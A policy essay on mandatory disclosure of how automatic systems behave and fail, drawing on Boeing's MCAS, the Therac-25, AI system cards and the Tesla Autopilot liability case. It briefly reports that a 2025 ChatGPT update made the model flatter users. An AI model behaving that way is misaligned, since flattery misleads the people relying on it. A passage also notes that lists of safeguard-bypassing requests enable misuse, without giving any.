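The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that sellers will reveal even unflattering facts without being forced to. Milgrom's later survey of the subject, *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008), gives the example of a salesman whose chart shows one furnace with a lower lifetime cost. A sensible customer asks what the salesman left off the chart. If all customers think this way, staying silent hurts the seller.

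In a simple example, four machines have hidden costs to the buyer of $0, $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000. Each seller knows its own machine's hidden cost and can either prove it or say nothing. Buyers know the four figures but not which machine has which, so they reduce the price of each machine whose seller says nothing by the average hidden cost of all such machines.

| Machines whose sellers are silent | Deduction for silence | Sellers who do better by disclosing |
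|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20, 30 | 15 | 0 (gains 15) and 10 (gains 5) |
| 20, 30 | 25 | 20 (gains 5) |
| 30 | 30 | None |

The sellers of the two best machines disclose first because they lose by being grouped with the rest. This raises the average cost of the machines whose behaviour is still undisclosed, so the next seller discloses too. Eventually only the seller of the worst machine has not disclosed, and buyers can infer that its machine is the worst. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked for safety-critical systems, a disclosure law would add little except paperwork.

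It depends on buyers knowing that there is something to ask about. Suppose that only 40 per cent of buyers suspect a hidden cost and the rest deduct nothing for silence. The average deduction at the start is then

0.4 × 15 = 6,

so only the seller with no hidden cost gains by speaking. The other three machines have an average cost of 20, which makes the new deduction

0.4 × 20 = 8.

The seller whose machine has a hidden cost of 10 would lose 2 by revealing it, so the unravelling stops with three of the four sellers still silent. With MCAS, the share of suspicious buyers was probably much lower than 40 per cent, because an airline that had never heard of the function could hardly demand a discount for Boeing's silence about it.

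The model also assumes that the buyer bears the hidden cost. An airline buys the aircraft, but its pilots and passengers take most of the risk. Suppose telling pilots about a function means training that costs the airline 10 per aircraft and reduces its own expected accident losses by 2. The airline is then better off by 8 if its pilots aren't told. Southwest's contract for the MAX, which promised a discount if pilots needed simulator sessions, shows that an airline could put a price on avoiding training.

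Sellers may also not know how their own systems behave. OpenAI did not know that its April 2025 update had made ChatGPT flatter people, so its silence did not mean it was hiding the problem. When some silent sellers have something to hide and others haven't looked, buyers can't assume the worst of them all. Buyers also can't always check what sellers tell them, as with Epic's accuracy figures for its sepsis model.

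Some companies disclose without being required to. AI developers publish system cards that include embarrassing results, and IBM came close to a full score on the 2025 transparency index. But xAI and Midjourney revealed very little, which they would probably not have done if customers punished silence as the theory predicts. A legal duty would matter most for companies like these, and for hazards that no customer would think to ask about.

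### Objections to compulsion

An airliner makes many automatic adjustments on every flight, and a law that required manufacturers to describe each one would make the few that matter hard to find. Legislators would probably make this worse over time, because every accident gives them a reason to add to the manual and they rarely have a reason to cut it. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) points out that lawmakers consider each disclosure separately, while readers have to fit them all into the same limited time.

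The risk of giving operators too much information is a good argument for a narrow duty, but someone has to choose what operators learn whether or not a duty exists. Without one, much of that choice falls to the manufacturer, which profits from a shorter training course. In experiments, displays that showed more information seldom increased workload, and pilots can study a manual entry on the ground. A regulator worried about manuals growing too long could require the manufacturer to propose a cut whenever it adds an entry.

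Boeing objected that existing procedures were enough. A general checklist has an advantage over a list of causes because it also works for causes that nobody foresaw. A separate entry for every function could tempt pilots to stop and diagnose a fault, which may use up the seconds in which they should be reaching for a switch.

A manufacturer can test whether a checklist covers a fault by putting crews who know nothing about the function in a simulator, setting off every alarm the fault would trigger, and seeing whether they choose the right procedure. The law could allow manufacturers to omit a separate procedure only if crews pass this test. The manual should still describe the function, because pilots and engineers have to work out afterwards what happened. Lion Air 043 landed safely, but the next crew took off with the same bad sensor.

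Companies also have secrets worth protecting. A competitor can easily get hold of a manual, and a detailed account of a control system may reveal the results of years of expensive work. For an AI developer, the choice of training data may be worth more than anything it could patent.

However, operators mostly need to know how a system behaves, and a competitor could often learn that by buying one. AECL refused to give hospitals its source code, but technicians at Tyler only needed to know that the machine could fire at the wrong strength if they changed the beam type within eight seconds of finishing data entry. Likewise, a hospital can judge a sepsis model from its results on elderly patients without knowing how to build it. If a threshold or a piece of code really is secret and matters to safety, the manufacturer can give it to the regulator in confidence.

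Security is a harder objection to answer. A manual explaining that the cockpit door opens when the cabin suddenly loses pressure is useful to hijackers as well as pilots. A list of requests that get past an AI system's safeguards shows people how to misuse it. A manufacturer also cannot rely on thousands of pilots to keep a secret.

In such cases, manufacturers should sometimes withhold details, but rarely the effect. A crew needs to know that a door may be designed to burst open in a decompression, but not the exact pressure at which its latch releases. An AI developer can tell deployers that a filter misses a certain kind of request without publishing examples, and can fix the weakness before releasing more details. Somebody other than the manufacturer should judge claims that disclosure would be dangerous, because they are convenient for a company with something to hide. In the Polish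 train dispute, Newag has also argued that interfering with its software could endanger passengers.

Lawyers may worry more about candour, because every failure mode that a company writes down can become evidence against it in court. A cautious lawyer who saw Boeing's written finding about slow responses to MCAS might advise the next team to leave out such a finding, or not to run the test. If the duty covered only what the company knows, a company that followed this advice would have less to disclose.

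The law can reduce this problem by specifying some of the tests that manufacturers must run, so that they cannot plead ignorance. It can also stop plaintiffs from using a disclosure as an admission that a product is defective, while still letting them use the underlying facts. Without this protection, some companies would probably become more guarded, though silence also carries legal risks. For example, the statement of facts in Boeing's criminal case was mostly about what its staff had not told the FAA.

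### Disclosure that informs nobody

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have made the broadest attack on mandatory disclosure. They searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred disclosure requirements, on subjects from mortgages to dog breeding. They also reviewed the research and concluded that such rules generally fail. Ben-Shahar (2014) later wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

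Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that a disclosure can fail at several stages. Legislators may ask for too much or word the requirement too vaguely, companies may struggle to work out what to write, and readers may ignore or misunderstand the result. They cite a study of the European Union's recommended wording for the side effects of medicines, which uses "common" for an effect that 1 to 10 per cent of patients experience. Patients took the word to mean about 45 per cent, and doctors about 25 per cent. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that disclosure displaces better regulation. This is a serious objection if a warning in a manual lets a manufacturer keep a dangerous design.

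Most of the professors' cases involve an amateur who faces an unfamiliar choice once, such as a borrower signing a mortgage. They accept that people who make a decision regularly become expert at it. A pilot or a reactor operator does the same job for years, and an employer can make time for study and test what they have learned. The professors also concede that very simple information sometimes works. After Los Angeles County made restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window, customers seem to have paid attention and restaurants became cleaner. *Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, argues that the professors overreach and ignore many situations in which mandatory disclosure seems to work.

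Restaurant grades are relevant to aviation because they changed the behaviour of the restaurants that had to display them. Similarly, a company that has to explain to a regulator why a single sensor can cause an airliner's nose to pitch down may decide to add a second sensor without being asked.

Professional training does not fully answer the objection, since the doctors in the study also misread "common". The objection is strongest when the operator is an ordinary driver who taps "accept" on a screen, or an office worker using an AI tool that a manager bought. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) urge policymakers to ask which problems need a real regulatory response and what would help.

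### Better designs and independent training reviews

Removing a hazard is usually better than describing it to operators, because a description only helps if they remember it. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors, so a pilot no longer has to notice that one of them is wrong.

But a safety feature is often itself an automatic function. Automatic Thrust Restoration and the load reduction device on the MAX's engines were both meant to protect the aircraft. The software planned to keep the device's smoke out of the cockpit will close a valve without the crew's command, and pilots will need to know about that too. Redesign also takes time, and until AECL repaired the Therac-25, hospitals had only a warning to protect their patients.

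Independent review of training is a good remedy for honest misjudgement, but only if the reviewer has accurate information, which the FAA's training group lacked for the MAX. Manufacturers therefore have to disclose system behaviour to the reviewer first. Outside aviation and nuclear power, there may be no reviewer. For example, a driver who buys a car that steers itself takes no test on the car's limits.

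### Liability for failure to warn

Courts can also make a manufacturer compensate people who are injured because it failed to warn adequately of a danger. In the US, this duty to warn applies to products of all kinds, and legislatures don't have to foresee the particular function that causes the harm.

*Benavides v. Tesla* tested the idea on driver assistance. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must supervise it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), McGee dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. His car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

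Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to end the case before trial. She dismissed a claim that the car had a manufacturing defect. She also dismissed a claim of negligent misrepresentation, because Tesla owed no direct duty to the two victims, according to the law firm WSHB. She let stand the claims that Autopilot had a defective design and that Tesla had failed to warn of its dangers.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) described the arguments about design in a June order. The plaintiffs' experts said that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it had not designed the system for, and did too little to make sure they were paying attention. They pointed out that General Motors already restricted its own system to suitable roads, and that the NTSB had recommended such limits to carmakers in 2017. Tesla replied that its design met the industry standards of 2019,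 which left drivers to decide when to use the system. The judge found enough evidence for a jury to decide.

Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn drivers to watch the road, because everyone knows it is dangerous not to. It had still warned McGee, who had to agree on screen to keep his hands on the wheel and pay attention before he first used the steering function. Judge Bloom thought the warnings in the owner's manual seemed unambiguous, but she let the claim go ahead partly because the plaintiffs argued that the warnings were "inadequate due to their inaccessibility", as Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial* (2025) reported. SAS had a similar problem with its MD-80 manuals, in which the description of a function was accurate but hard to find.

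A general instruction to pay attention also leaves out how the car behaves. Tesla told the court that its emergency braking and collision warning were designed to prevent a crash with a vehicle travelling ahead in the same lane, not with the side of a stationary one. One of the plaintiffs' experts said the car had detected the Tahoe and Angulo but neither braked nor warned McGee in time. Another said this contradicted the owner's manual. McGee testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. A driver who knew the limits Tesla described in court would have had a more specific reason to keep his eyes on the road, although McGee might still have reached for his phone.

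#### The verdict

In August 2025 the jury assigned Tesla 33 per cent of the fault, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), so it held McGee mainly to blame. He had already settled separately with the plaintiffs. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* lists the damages against Tesla as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company and deter others. Electrek (2026) calls the verdict the first major win for plaintiffs against Tesla in a case about a death involving Autopilot.

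Tesla had refused an offer to settle for $60 million. In a motion that August, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, that it had given extensive warnings, and that a lack of warnings could not have caused the crash. *Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial* reports that the company called him "reckless in the extreme" and said he had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator. Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it.

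Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support the company. They want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to

3 × ($19.5 million + $23.1 million) ≈ $128 million.

The plaintiffs responded in September that McGee "was misled", according to Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*. They seem to have meant that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Autopilot's name and promotion misled him about its safety. On 9 November 2026 Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the award, according to Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, and the court had apparently not ruled.

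#### What liability can and cannot do

The case is weak evidence about disclosure alone, because the jury considered the design and the warnings together. But it does suggest that a company cannot rely on a warning to excuse a design that makes inattention likely. A warning to McGee also could not have given the two victims a choice about the risk. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this was the first such case in which the victim was a third party.

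Lawsuits can also reveal facts that a company never meant to publish. Leveson and Turner relied partly on lawsuits to reconstruct the Therac-25 accidents. But a lawsuit starts after somebody has been hurt, and in the Tesla case the verdict came more than six years after the crash. Many similar cases against Tesla were dismissed or settled before trial, according to Fortune (2025), and other users seldom learn much from settlements.

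Business groups argue that the verdict could stifle new products (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects in particular to a duty to install features that are not standard in the industry. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both sides have a stake in the answer. For disclosure, the more practical weakness of liability is that a manufacturer learns only afterwards what it should have disclosed, whereas a written duty can specify this in advance.

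### Drafting a duty

The hardest part of a disclosure rule to write is the definition of what triggers it. If the duty depends on the manufacturer's own severity rating, a company that underestimates a danger may not have to disclose it, as might have happened with Boeing's "major" rating for MCAS. A list of effects that require disclosure, such as a change in the flight path, is harder to evade but would not cover the cockpit door and smoke cases.

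A better trigger for disclosure would cover any function that acts without an order and changes what operators have to do, or their ability to see, breathe, communicate or control the machine. It would also cover every failure for which the safety assessment relies on the operator. It could exclude routine adjustments that nobody would notice. An AI system that learns from examples has no complete list of functions, so the duty would have to cover its known failures, test results and untested conditions.

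Different recipients need different amounts of detail. The regulator should receive the full analysis, and the law should name the office that sets training as a recipient, because Boeing's information about MCAS reached the wrong part of the FAA. The operating organisation needs the history of failures and enough detail to plan its courses and maintenance. Operators need a short entry. A firm that builds a product on another company's AI model should have to pass the developer's warnings on to its own customers.

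Manufacturers have to disclose a new function before the regulator decides on training, and a change before it takes effect. Failures in service are more difficult because the manufacturer may not yet know the cause, but it could still send a provisional notice describing what happened and stating that the cause is unknown. The staff at Yakima would have learned more from such a notice about the Hamilton injury than from AECL's two pages of reassurance. The notice should be due within days, since the two overdoses at Tyler were 21 days apart and a 30-day limit would have been too long.

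The form of the entry matters as much as its presence. An operator in trouble knows the symptoms and not the name of the function, so the manual should list it under what the operator will see or feel. The entry itself should give:

- what sets the function off, including a single failed part;
- how a failure looks, with the other alarms it causes;
- what to do, and what will make matters worse;
- what has changed since the last version.

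If the entry covers how often something happens, a figure is safer than a word like "common", though Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite evidence that patients overestimate risks even when they see the percentage.

A signature or a click shows only that someone received the information. McGee had clicked. A regulator could instead question a few operators chosen at random. If a fifth of an airline's pilots did not know about a function, the chance that 20 of them would include at least one who didn't is

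1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99.

That is an easy way to discover that a notice hasn't worked. For failures that demand a fast or difficult response, the manufacturer should also have to test ordinary crews in a simulator without telling them what is coming. Nobody can test every car owner this way, so for consumer products the law should rely more on limits built into the design.

Finally, the penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the gain from silence, allowing for the chance of getting away with it. Boeing saved an estimated $243.6 million by avoiding simulator training. If a company expected regulators to catch one such omission in four, a fine would have to exceed

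$243.6 million ÷ 0.25 ≈ $974 million

to make silence unprofitable. Few legislatures would authorise a fine of that size for a missing paragraph. The power to delay approval of the product may be more useful, because it costs the company money at once and does not require proof that anyone meant to deceive. Fines can then depend on conduct, with a low one for a company that corrects its own mistake quickly and a high one for deliberate concealment. A company that skips a required test should pay as much as one that hides the result, because otherwise it would be cheaper not to look.
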